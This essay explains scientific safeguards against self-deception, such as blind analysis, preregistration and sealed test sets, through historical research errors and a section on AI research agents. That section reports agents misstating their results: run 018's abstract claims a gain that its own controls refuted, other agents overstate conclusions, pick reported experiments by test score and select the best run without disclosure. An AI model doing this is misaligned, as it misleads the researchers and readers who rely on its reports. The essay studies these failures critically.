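# Scientific safeguards against self-deception, and how they could be built into AI research agents

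## What does it mean for a researcher, or an AI research agent, to check its own work?

Self-verification is the checking that researchers do on their own work before they report it. They rerun the code, check whether the numbers are plausible, and ask whether the data support the claim they are about to make in the abstract. Scientists have long known that this is not enough, because the person checking usually knows which answer would be welcome. So they have added procedures that keep information from the researcher, hold the researcher to an earlier decision, or bring in a second person. An early example is the French royal commission that in 1784 tested the claims of mesmerism, a healing practice based on a supposed vital fluid. The commissioners blindfolded people who seemed to respond to the treatment and found that they could not tell which objects a mesmerist had charged with the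 fluid.

The same need now arises with AI research agents, systems that plan experiments, write and run the code, and report results with little human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which includes any system built on a large language model that, rather than a human, chooses the next action within at least one stage of research. Some of the 24 systems in the survey go from an idea to a finished manuscript.

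### The research loop, and one agent's way through it

Empirical research goes through six steps: a question, a design for a study that could answer it, code, data, an analysis and a report. The report tends to raise the next question, so the steps form a loop. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes five runs in which an agent took all six steps without research advice from any human. This section looks closely at the last of them, run 018.

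The agent was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, working through the coding tool Codex on a laptop. Its instructions set only a broad area, new technology applied to a societal problem. It listed seven recent technologies, wrote 17 candidate questions and, after an hour, chose to test whether satellite embeddings help to match wetlands that have similar water regimes. An embedding here is a list of numbers, computed by a neural network, that summarises a year of satellite images of one place. A water regime is the pattern of flooding and drying.

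At the design stage, the agent sent its top five questions to a second model, GPT-6 Astra, which raised 21 points, six of them about the wetlands. As a result, the agent changed the comparison so that the embeddings had to improve on a strong baseline built from public data about terrain, surface water and drainage. It also planned null controls, one of which shuffled the embeddings so that they no longer described the places they belonged to. If shuffled embeddings change the matching as much as real ones, the change can't be attributed to what the real ones describe about each place. Before seeing any results, the agent wrote a rule for when it would have to qualify its claim.

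It then wrote the code, gathered the data, ran the analysis and drafted a paper within twelve working hours. In the control runs, shuffling the embeddings or changing the random seed (the starting value for the computer's random numbers) moved the result as much as the real embeddings did. The agent still presented the improvement in its abstract, without applying its own rule.

Claude Opus 5.5, a reviewing agent from another developer, Anthropic, caught this. It had the plans, code and logs, and it reran the study and reproduced the paper byte for byte. Its one critical finding concerned the abstract. The first agent then rewrote the main result to state that the study had not shown any gain from the embeddings.

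This is thin evidence of how good such research is. Only AI models have judged the five papers, the reviewer reran the agent's own code without writing a separate version, and Claude Opus 5.5 also drafted the paper that reports all this, under Fujimura's direction. But the run does show that an agent can have the right controls, numbers and rule in its files and still write a wrong abstract.

Ding and colleagues find a similar pattern across the loop. Checks are strongest in the middle, at code and execution, where a program either runs or fails and anyone can compare the numbers. They are weaker at the start, where nobody can look up whether an unexplored question will turn out to be a good one, and at the end, where one language model often grades another. Developers also don't always publish what an outside checker would need. Of the 24 systems, 83% come with public code, but only 38%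 come with the random seeds or execution traces that would let someone reproduce a particular run.

### Mistakes, biased choices and overstated conclusions

A plain mistake is a step that does not do what its author meant it to do, and nobody defends it once someone points it out. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a diagnostic study of agents on 100 research tasks, describes an agent that reported the contact area between a protein and a strand of DNA as 47 square ångströms, where a specialist would expect more than 1,000. The agent probably mixed up its units, since one square nanometre is 100 square ångströms. Checking the order of magnitude takes almost no effort and catches most bugs of this sort.

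Agents can sometimes do such checks themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them, then had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. One agent had already committed to a negative finding when a replication seemed to reverse it. The agent spot-checked the statistics and found an error. This doesn't show whether it would have checked a number that agreed with its draft as carefully.

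A biased choice is harder to identify, because every option is defensible and the fault lies in letting the result decide between them. Psychologists, for example, routinely discard reaction times that are too fast to be genuine. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) looked through about 30 articles in one journal to see what "too fast" meant. Some researchers dropped the fastest 2.5% of responses, while others dropped responses below a cutoff of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Because none of these rules is wrong, researchers can easily settle on the one that gives the result they prefer. This freedom to choose among defensible options, any of which can change the result, is called analytic flexibility.

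Fujimura's own study contains an example of this. The plan called for five runs and left out the pilot. After three results were in, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot and skip the last run. The change is defensible because the pilot had used the same frozen system. Fujimura also reports it as a deviation, so readers can discount it, which they can't do with most analyses.

A clean analysis can still end in an overstated conclusion, as happened in run 018 and in the second paper in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. For that paper, the agent had to build an alarm that goes off when a certain kind of prediction model loses accuracy on new data, using signals from inside the model. It tried several signals, they failed, and it concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the question for months, called this "a huge leap" and gave the paper the lowest possible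 score. The agent's own reviewing subagent had already objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not establish the general claim. But the review listed that objection among many smaller ones and the agent gave it no special weight, so the ability to find a fault did not ensure that the agent acted on it.

Rerunning the code is the check that agents do most readily, but it is of limited use against these problems because the same code will repeat the same mistake. *Beyond the Text* (2026) reports an audit of 96 repositories produced by research agents. In 28 of them, there was at least one mismatch between what the paper claimed and what the code did. In eight repositories, the published numbers could be reproduced even though the code did something other than what the paper described.

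### Significance tests and p-hacking

Biased choices do the most damage when researchers use significance tests. Suppose a researcher gives a drug to one group of patients and a placebo to another, and the first group does a little better. The null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing and the difference is due to luck. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. In many fields, researchers call a result "significant" when p falls below 0.05. With that threshold, when the null hypothesis is true, about one test in twenty will still give a significant result, which is called a false positive.

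Now suppose the researcher runs 20 independent tests, and there is nothing to find in any of them. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly coming out non-significant. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, and the chance of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

1 − 0.95^20 = 1 − 0.358 ≈ 0.64

So the researcher has a 64% chance of getting a publishable result for a drug that does nothing. If everyone knows there were 20 tests, dividing the threshold by 20, to 0.0025, brings the overall risk back to just under 5%. This correction fails when the researcher reports one test and doesn't mention the other 19. Trying analyses until one gives a significant result, and reporting only that one, is called p-hacking.

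Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the arithmetic is less clean. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 samples with no effect in them and counted how often a flexible researcher would find one anyway:

| What the researcher allows | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
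| Try the analysis with and without gender as a factor | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report whichever comparison works | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

They also demonstrated this with real participants. Students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a neutral instrumental piece, then gave their birth dates. In the report, which contained no false numbers, the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger after an adjustment for their fathers' ages (p = 0.040).

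None of this requires dishonesty. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that they and many colleagues had dropped outcomes or participants to reach significance, and had thought it wrong "the way it is wrong to jaywalk". The simulations changed their minds. Researchers disagree about how much these practices harm science as a whole. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* models researchers who run a series of similar experiments and publish only the one that works, and concludes that replicability may suffer little. That kind of view is at least arguable, because repeated attempts also raise the chance of detecting a real effect, but it offers little reassurance to someone reading a single paper.

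Existing estimates of false positives from p-hacking assume that researchers try only a few analyses. In *Big little lies* (2023), Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated twelve p-hacking strategies and got roughly 40% false positives from ten unrelated outcomes, as the formula predicts. They kept the number of attempts low, explicitly assuming that researchers do not write a script to loop through the options. An agent routinely writes such scripts, and at 100 independent tests the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4%. The same problem arises without p-values when an agent picks the best of many near-identical training runs, and *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a case of agents doing this with little or no disclosure.

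### Training, validation and holdout data

Machine learning developers guard against misleadingly good results by splitting the data. They train models on the training data and compare them repeatedly on a validation set. Because they pick the model that happens to score best there, its validation score is too optimistic. They therefore keep a holdout (often called the test set) out of model building and use it to estimate how well the result generalizes. That estimate is reliable only while the holdout has no influence on what gets chosen. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two agent systems of that time on an invented classification task and found that neither looked at the test data during training. However, both used the test scores to choose which experiments to report, favouring high scores even where the training or validation results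 were weak, so the holdout became a second validation set. Adaptive reuse, where the next experiment depends on earlier scores on the same data, can make a holdout unreliable more gradually.

### The safeguards

Scientists' procedures for guarding against these faults work by hiding information, deciding something in advance, or duplicating some of the work.

| Safeguard | What it hides, fixes or duplicates | Step of the loop | Main target |
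|---|---|---|---|
| Blind analysis | Hides the result while the analyst settles every step | Code, analysis | Biased choices |
| Preregistration | Fixes hypotheses and methods in a public, time-stamped record before anyone sees the data | Question, design | Biased choices |
| Analysis plan | Fixes the tests, exclusions and outcomes in advance | Design | Biased choices |
| Staged internal review | Duplicates judgment: colleagues must approve the work at set points before release | Design to report | All three faults |
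| Independent reanalysis | Duplicates the analysis: other people or agents work on the same data | Code, analysis | Mistakes, biased choices |
| Red team | Duplicates scrutiny: people or agents whose task is to find faults | Any step, before release | Mistakes, overstatement |
| Adversarial collaboration | Fixes which result would count against each of two rival theories | Question, design | Biased choices, overstatement |
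| Sealed test set | Hides the test data and allows one score, or very few | Data, analysis | Biased choices |

For human scientists, most of these safeguards need a second party, if only because people cannot unsee a result. An agent's harness, the software that runs it and controls which files, tools and scores it can reach, can withhold a result without relying on a colleague to keep it secret, but someone has to set it up that way. In Fujimura's system, the instructions forbade the agent to read files from earlier runs, but nothing would have stopped it from reading them. Plans have the same problem, because an agent can write one in seconds and then leave it out of the abstract, as happened in run 018.

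It is also unclear who counts as someone else. The reviewer could be a fresh copy of the same model with no memory of the run, a model from another company, or a person. What the reviewer can see matters too. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for faults in agents' research, it was right 51% of the time from the finished paper alone, hardly better than guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. Which of these safeguards can an agent apply to itself, and which work only when someone else holds the data, the plan or the power to refuse publication?

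## Why do researchers miss their own errors?

Researchers often stop looking for errors once they get the answer they expected. Roger Barlow's *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how this happens. A physicist extracts a result and compares it with accepted theory or earlier experiments. If the result disagrees with them, the physicist looks for a bug in the analysis, probably finds one, and keeps fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. Each fix may be correct. The mistake is to stop when the result agrees, rather than when there is good reason to think that no substantial errors remain.

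Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, but the accepted value is 8 because earlier experiments got it wrong. A physicist runs a new analysis that contains two bugs, one that adds 3 to the result and one that subtracts 2, so the first result is 10 + 3 − 2 = 11. Because 11 is well above 8, the physicist looks for a mistake, then finds and fixes the bug that adds 3. The result is now 8, which matches the accepted value, so the physicist stops looking and the other bug stays in the code. Fixing a real bug has moved the result further from the truth, and the published number will look like independent support for the old one.

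If the accepted value had been 10, the same habit would have done no harm. Removing the first bug would have given 8, and because that disagreed with the accepted value, the researchers would have kept looking and removed the second bug too. So the habit does harm when the accepted value is wrong, which is also when a new measurement is most useful.

It makes sense to search harder for errors after a surprising result. Nobody throws out the conservation of energy because one experiment contradicts it, as Yanai and Lercher (2021) point out in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*. But agreement is a poor reason to stop searching. Aaron Roodman claims in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* that agreement with earlier results carries no real information about whether an analysis is correct. That is a little too strong, since matching a value that is known to be right does suggest that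 any remaining errors are small or cancel out. Agreement doesn't help, though, when the value itself is in question.

### The record in physics

Physical constants are useful for studying this habit because later measurements show which earlier ones were wrong. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) traces measurements of the speed of light. Four measurements between 1935 and 1941 gave 299,774, 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776 kilometres per second. The modern value is about 299,792, and four measurements published between 1947 and 1950 were all between 299,792 and 299,796.

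In 1957 Raymond Birge, who had compiled the recommended value, reviewed eight of the older results, which six investigators had obtained with four different methods. The results agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated errors predicted, and all were wrong in the same direction. Birge gave the same explanation as Barlow, that an investigator removes sources of error until the result is close to the accepted value and then stops.

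Error bars that were too small could explain part of this. Birge had given the 1935 measurement an uncertainty of 6 km/s after separating its "good" observations from its "bad" ones. With all the observations included, the uncertainty is 13.3 km/s and the modern value is only 1.3 standard deviations away. But larger errors should have scattered the results more widely, which makes the agreement between experiments harder to explain. Some experiments may have shared a flaw, since two of the investigators used the same kind of optical device. Birge also suggested a correction for the speed of light in air, which raised those two investigators' published values by 7 and 3 km/s. The correction moved both results towards the accepted value and towards the truth, so we can't tell from the published numbers how much of the agreement came from bias.

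*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) found that, across physical constants in general, physicists consistently stated uncertainties smaller than their actual errors. Recommended values often jumped outside their old error bars instead of showing the slow drift that people usually associate with this kind of bias. Overconfidence alone could produce these jumps, because researchers can't quantify errors they haven't thought of.

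The Particle Data Group compiles measurements of particle properties, and its plots of these measurements over time show something closer to a drift. Barlow notes that some values change a great deal over the years, but never by more than one standard deviation at a time. In a lecture at the University of Rochester, Segev BenZvi pointed out that new measurements in these plots scatter around the previous result, when they should scatter around the long-run average. This pattern would appear if physicists stopped looking for errors once they matched the last published number, but also if successive experiments shared a calibration or a theoretical input. The plots also cover only selected properties.

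The best-known version of the story is about the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan's value was too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Richard Feynman, later values rose little by little because physicists looked for faults in results far above Millikan's and looked less hard at results close to it. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects the published values its author could find, and they don't show this gradual rise. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan's value was 1.592. X-ray measurements gave 1.592 in 1928, 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931, and the modern value is 1.602. This looks more like a quick jump after a change of method. One oil-drop measurement in 1936 was below Millikan's. Feynman may still be right about what physicists did in their laboratories, since published values leave out discarded results,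 but he gave no source.

Results can also agree too well. Physicists measure this with χ² (chi-squared). They take each measurement's distance from the average, divide it by the stated uncertainty, square it, and add up the squares. For independent measurements with correct error bars, the total should be close to the number of measurements minus one. In an example from Roodman, 14 measurements of the ratio between two particles' lifetimes had a χ² of 4.5, when it should have been about 13. A value that low turns up only 1.5% of the time. Barlow reports similarly close agreement among measurements of the electroweak force from two accelerators, LEP in Geneva and SLC in California.

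The innocent explanation here is that the error bars were too large. This is plausible, because Barlow complains in the same paper that physicists guess at an uncertainty, inflate the guess and call it "conservative". Roodman accepts that no single average proves bias, but the overall impression leaves him with little doubt that it occurs. It is reasonable to conclude that the bias exists, but we can't tell from the historical record how large its effect is.

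### Experiments on biased judgment

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. To test for it, Yanai and Lercher asked 171 computer science students whether they expected wealth and happiness to rise together. They then showed all the students the same plot of invented data, in which richer people were less happy overall but happier within each age group. Of the 119 students who had expected a positive relationship, 42 (35%) said the data suggested that wealth leads to happiness, compared with 7 of the other 52 (13%).

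The expectation helped here, because Yanai and Lercher regard "yes" as the better reading of the plot. But most of the students who expected a positive relationship still said no. The students also weren't assigned their expectations at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read plots.

People also judge their own arguments more leniently than other people's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had 237 people solve five logic problems online and explain each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the experimenters told participants that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as another person's.

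About half the participants (53%) later said they had noticed a switch. Among the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for right ones, so they were not simply dismissing any argument they believed came from a stranger.

Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the objection that the people who noticed the switch tended to be better reasoners, and that the others may not have been paying much attention. This limits how far the percentages apply to careful professionals. But inattention alone wouldn't explain why people picked out their bad arguments more often than their good ones. To test whether practice was the explanation, Trouche and colleagues ran a second experiment with 174 people, who gave a quick answer to every problem before arguing for any of their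 answers. The rejection rate was almost the same, at 58%.

Trouche and colleagues think people are lenient with an argument because they agree with its conclusion, and would be just as lenient if it came from a stranger. If so, a colleague who hopes for the same result is not much of a check on a researcher's errors.

A third reason researchers miss errors is that their attention is on something else. In *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020), Yanai and Lercher describe giving students a file with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 invented people. One group had to test three specific hypotheses, about averages and correlations, and say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla. The odds of finding it were 4.8 times higher for students without a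 hypothesis.

This experiment had only 33 students and a p-value of 0.034. The students with hypotheses also had more to do, and none of their tasks required a plot. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, reject the broader conclusion because they think nobody can observe anything without some hypothesis. They may be right, but the practical lesson still holds. The students could have answered all three questions correctly without noticing that the data were absurd, and a researcher can miss a corrupted column in the same way.

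### Forking paths

Bias can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write a statistical test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for the choices about whom to exclude, how to code the answers and which groups to compare. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, the p-value is valid. A p-hacker tries many values of φ and reports the best. With forking paths, the researcher computes only one test but would have chosen a different one if the data had looked different. The choices depend on the data, so the test is T(y; φ(y)).

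Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem when it is about health care or about the military. If the pattern shows up only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological. If it shows up only among women, perhaps women are more sensitive to context. Suppose that in fact there is no effect, and that the study has equally large and equally noisy samples of men and women. The researcher looks at a plot, sees a bigger difference among the men, and tests only the men. Because the researcher always tests the larger difference, the result is significant whenever either group would have given a significant result:

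1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

That is nearly double the advertised 5%, from a single test.

Gelman and Loken give the real example of a study that linked men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. One of its key results was not significant among Americans when the researchers used the questionnaire from their Danish sample, but it became significant after they dropped two questions that had worked poorly in the United States. Dropping unreliable questions is normal practice, but the researchers might not have examined those questions so closely if the full questionnaire had given the result they expected.

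Gelman and Loken criticise researchers for what they would have done with other data. They admit that this may seem unfair, but a p-value also concerns data that the researcher might have seen and didn't. Daryl Bem, a psychologist who claimed to have found evidence of extrasensory perception, defended his work by saying that he had a specific hypothesis beforehand, that people would guess the future position of erotic pictures more often than chance. Gelman and Loken believe him, but argue that the theory behind his hypothesis could have accommodated other results, including guesses that were worse than chance. They can't prove that Bem would have accepted such a result as support, and their argument matters less where effects are large and measurements precise. Still, it explains why researchers can be sincere when they deny p-hacking, since they correctly remember running only one analysis.

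### Incentives and inherited code

Checking a welcome result takes time and may leave the researcher without a paper. Yanai and Lercher add that editors and reviewers like a story that moves from a logical hypothesis to a rigorous test, so papers often leave out the exploration that led to the finding. They base this on colleagues' accounts and their own experience of publishing, which don't show how common the omission is.

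Researchers also pick up errors from one another. Barlow describes a bad habit that spreads among graduate students, who change a selection threshold by an arbitrary amount, which is a sensible check, and then wrongly add the resulting change to their estimate of the error. Colleagues who learned the same habit are unlikely to object. Similarly, a bug in a shared code library can give several groups the same wrong answer, and they will become more confident when they compare results and find that they agree.

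### Which safeguard answers which cause?

| Why the error survives | Safeguards that address it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The search stops at the expected answer | Blind analysis, because the analyst can't tell whether a fix has brought the result closer | The analyst may stop too early for other reasons, such as a deadline |
| Expectations shape how people read ambiguous data | Blind analysis, adversarial collaboration | Both sides may share an assumption |
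| People go easy on arguments they agree with | Red team, staged internal review | The reviewers may want the same result |
| The data influence the choice of test | Preregistration, analysis plan; in machine learning, a sealed test set | The plan may leave choices open |
| A hypothesis takes up all the attention | Independent reanalysis by people who don't have that hypothesis | They may not look at the raw data either |
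| Several groups use the same faulty code | Independent reanalysis with separately written code | The data may contain the fault |
| A welcome result is worth more than a correct one | A decision to publish before anyone knows the result | Researchers may still choose questions with safe answers |

Some of these safeguards can interfere with each other. An analysis plan closes off forking paths, but it also gives the researcher a list of specific questions, like the list that kept students from seeing the gorilla. A good plan should therefore include some open-ended inspection of the data, such as plotting every variable, and the researcher should report anything found that way as exploratory.

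## What do famous errors found by outsiders have in common?

Plotting every variable would probably have prevented a recent retraction in climate economics. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a paper in *Nature* that put the cost of climate change at $38 trillion a year by 2049. They had compared past temperature and rainfall with economic growth in regions around the world, then used the relationship to project future losses. In their data, Uzbekistan's economy shrank by nearly 90% in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90% in 2010. World Bank growth figures for the country stay between −0.2% and 7.7% over the past 40 years, according to Fergana, a Central Asian news agency.

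Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who directs Stanford's Global Policy Laboratory, found the problem by rerunning the analysis with one country left out at a time, according to the Daily Herald. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss of world GDP by 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, and the projected loss by 2050 fell from 19% to 6%, The Daily Climate reports. One small country can change the result this much because a regression normally minimises squared errors, so a miss of 90 percentage points counts 900 times as much as a miss of 3.

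The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) attributes the error to a faulty conversion of Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999. The authors corrected the figures and also changed how their model controls for underlying economic trends, and their damage estimate fell from 19% to 17%. Because they made both changes, the new estimate doesn't show the effect of the data correction alone. The new controls may well be better, but the authors chose them after critics had challenged the original estimate, so the choice is a possible forking path.

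Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, raised a separate problem. Economies in different regions rise and fall together, so the data contain fewer independent observations than the model assumed. He argued that the results were not statistically significant once he allowed for this. He told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignores links between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors replied that the correlations fade with distance. Schötz was not on the team, but he also works at the Potsdam Institute.

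*Nature* corrected some misprinted rows of data in July 2024 but left the Uzbek figures in place. It retracted the paper in December 2025 because the changes needed were too large for a correction. Blind analysis would have done little to help, since hiding the final estimate doesn't make a 90% collapse in the Uzbek figures easier to notice. An analysis plan that required repeating the analysis without each country in turn would have exposed the problem quickly.

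### A spreadsheet slip and a disputed average

The best-known spreadsheet error in economics accidentally left countries out of an analysis. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that advanced economies grew by about 3% a year when public debt was between 30% and 90% of GDP, but shrank by 0.1% a year when debt was above 90%. Their figures covered 20 countries from 1946 to 2009. Congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan cited their result as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth.

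*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) found that a formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. In the high-debt group, with debt above 90% of GDP, the error removed only Belgium, which had 25 years of data and average growth of 2.6%. Austria and Denmark never had debt that high, and Reinhart and Rogoff had already chosen to exclude the high-debt years of Australia and Canada.

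Seven countries were left, and Reinhart and Rogoff gave each of them equal weight. In the order Greece, Ireland, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, the calculation was:

(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) / 7 ≈ −0.1

The British figure covers 19 years, while New Zealand's covers only 1951 and was miscopied; it should be −7.6%. Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded New Zealand's four earlier high-debt years, and its economy grew by more than 7% in three of them. With those years included, New Zealand's average is 2.6% and the average for the seven countries is 1.4%.

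Herndon and colleagues calculated the effect of each step on average growth above the 90% threshold:

| Calculation | Average growth |
|---|---|
| All the data, with each year in each country counting equally | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet slip only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years and equal country weights, without the slip | 0.3% |
| All three together | 0.0% |
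| All three and the copying error | −0.1% |

The famous slip accounts for about 0.3 percentage points of the 2.3-point gap, whether one adds it to the full data or removes it from the published calculation. Most of the gap comes from the combined effect of two choices, the exclusions and the weighting.

The weighting is arguable, since Herndon and colleagues reject it but accept that 19 consecutive years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year in another. The exclusions are harder to defend, because Reinhart and Rogoff dropped the post-war years of three countries but kept the four from the United States, whose economy shrank in three of them. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error and said they had always relied more on medians. Correcting those medians reduced the fall in growth at the 90% threshold from 1.3 points to 0.4.

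Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, kept failing to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result from the data they had posted online. His supervisor Robert Pollin assumed that "he's got to be wrong" and took about a month to be persuaded, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff sent their working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, three years after they published. Herndon and his supervisors posted their critique eleven days later.

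A colleague who calculated the averages separately would have caught the slip, but that wouldn't have settled how to weight the countries. An analysis plan would have made Reinhart and Rogoff commit to a weighting rule, though they couldn't have proved that they wrote it before seeing the historical data, which anyone can look up.

### A swapped sign

Geoffrey Chang, a crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute, published the structure of the bacterial protein MsbA in 2001. Crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal and work back from the scattered rays to the positions of the atoms. The scattered rays come in pairs with slightly different intensities, and crystallographers use the sign of the difference to determine which of two mirror-image structures is real. *Retraction for Ma and Chang, Structure of the multidrug resistance efflux transporter* (Ma and Chang, 2007) explains that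 an in-house program had changed that sign, so the published structure was the mirror image of the real one. Chang's group had used the same program on other proteins, and he had to withdraw at least five papers.

Other papers had cited five of Chang's MsbA papers more than 720 times, according to The Scientist's *Retracted structures*. Some researchers doubted the structures because they didn't fit biochemical experiments or what was known about similar proteins. One recalled that they "knew it was wrong but couldn't prove why". In September 2006, Kaspar Locher's group in Switzerland published a structure that cast serious doubt on Chang's MsbA work. Chang then investigated and found the swap himself. He told a reporter for The Scientist that he had trusted the software's reading of the data as he would a social security number.

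Blinding wouldn't catch an error like this, and neither would rerunning the code. Even if Chang had settled every step of the analysis without seeing the structure, the program would still have swapped the sign. He could have checked the program against a second implementation, since conventional data-processing packages already existed, or run it on a protein whose structure was already certain. Either check takes little work, but a researcher who trusts the program may not think to do one, so it is safer for a laboratory to require such a check for all in-house code.

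### Shifted rows and reversed labels

In 2006 Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University announced a way to predict which cancer drug would work for a patient. They took laboratory cell lines that were sensitive or resistant to a drug, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and used those genes to classify patients' tumours. Several groups at MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, wanted to use the method, so the statisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes tried to reproduce it.

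Baggerly and Coombes (2009) report in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* that the genes the Duke group had listed for the drug cisplatin didn't separate sensitive from resistant cell lines. When they moved down one row in the data table for each gene, the separation appeared. Someone had shifted the list by one row, which made 41 of its 45 gene names wrong. The shift didn't explain the other four entries, which included measurements of ERCC1 and ERCC4, DNA repair genes that the Duke group had singled out as evidence that the signature made biological sense. The software didn't select any of the four, and two were not on the type of chip that had produced the data.

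Some errors could have reversed a doctor's decision. For every drug that Baggerly and Coombes could check more than once, at least one source had the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels reversed. In the test data for doxorubicin, only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one sample appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. The Duke group issued a correction and posted a new list of 95 samples, which contained 15 duplicates, six of them labelled both ways.

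When Baggerly and Coombes followed the method without these errors, it predicted no better than chance. They had published their first objections in 2007, and Potti and a colleague replied that the approach was "reproducible and robust". In 2009, clinical trials were still using the signatures to assign patients to drugs.

In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct by reporting false data. Baggerly and Coombes had earlier shown that the labels and lists were wrong, but we can't tell from their evidence whether each error was an accident. A shifted row is easy to produce innocently, and they describe similar slips in other groups' work.

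Keeping row names attached to the data prevents accidental shifts, and Baggerly and Coombes made this routine in their own group, but it doesn't stop someone from deliberately changing a label. A sealed test set protects against both. If another hospital had held the patients' outcomes and scored Duke's predictions, nobody at Duke could have duplicated or relabelled the test samples, and a method that did no better than chance would have failed.

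### Bacteria that were human DNA

A team led by Gregory Poore reported in 2020 that tumours contain microbes characteristic of each type of cancer. Using 17,625 samples from a public archive, the Cancer Genome Atlas, the team built classifiers that identified many cancers from microbial DNA with 95% to 100% accuracy. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, who reported the errors in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), became suspicious because the classifiers relied on microbes that nobody had found in people, including some from extreme environments. Their group included developers of Kraken, the program Poore's team had used to identify the microbes.

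Gihawi and colleagues found two errors. Poore's team had filtered out human DNA imperfectly, which left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human fragments per sample in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues rechecked. The team then compared these fragments with a database that contained no human genome but thousands of unfinished bacterial genomes, some contaminated with human DNA. Kraken therefore matched human fragments to bacteria. In bladder cancer, Poore's team counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per sample, while Gihawi and colleagues counted 36.

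The second error came from normalization, a step meant to remove differences between laboratories. It gave samples of the same cancer nearly identical values even where there was nothing to measure. None of the 79 tumours of one adrenal cancer contained any trace of the virus *Hepandensovirus*, yet after normalization 71 of them had the value 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples in the dataset had a value that low, so a classifier could recognise the cancer from this number alone.

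To test how much this mattered, Gihawi and colleagues used the original code to train classifiers only on normalized values from microbes and samples for which every original count was zero. The classifiers still detected a median of 94% of the target tumours. For 14 of the 32 cancers, they did at least as well as the published classifiers.

An ordinary holdout couldn't have caught this, because Poore's team normalized all the samples together, so the false signal was in the holdout too. A sealed test set would have caught it if the normalization code couldn't read the cancer types in that set. The team could also have run a null control like the one in Fujimura's run 018, by shuffling the cancer types before normalizing and checking whether a classifier could still "predict" them.

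More than a dozen other studies had used the data by the time Gihawi and colleagues posted their critique in July 2023. The original authors defended their conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* in February 2024, but *Nature* retracted the paper later that year. Some tumours do contain bacteria relevant to the disease. In 2026, *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* classed many reported links as statistically unreliable, but its laboratory experiments supported one between *Streptococcus anginosus* and oral cancer.

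### Welcome results, simple errors and access to the data

The mistakes in these five cases, such as a formula range that was too short, a changed sign or a shifted list, are simple and easy to understand once someone points them out. They stayed hidden because researchers made them while moving or converting data, steps that papers rarely describe in detail. As far as the published accounts show, none of the teams had a colleague repeat the faulty step with separately written code. Citations did not provide this check either, because the researchers behind the later cancer studies downloaded the same faulty numbers.

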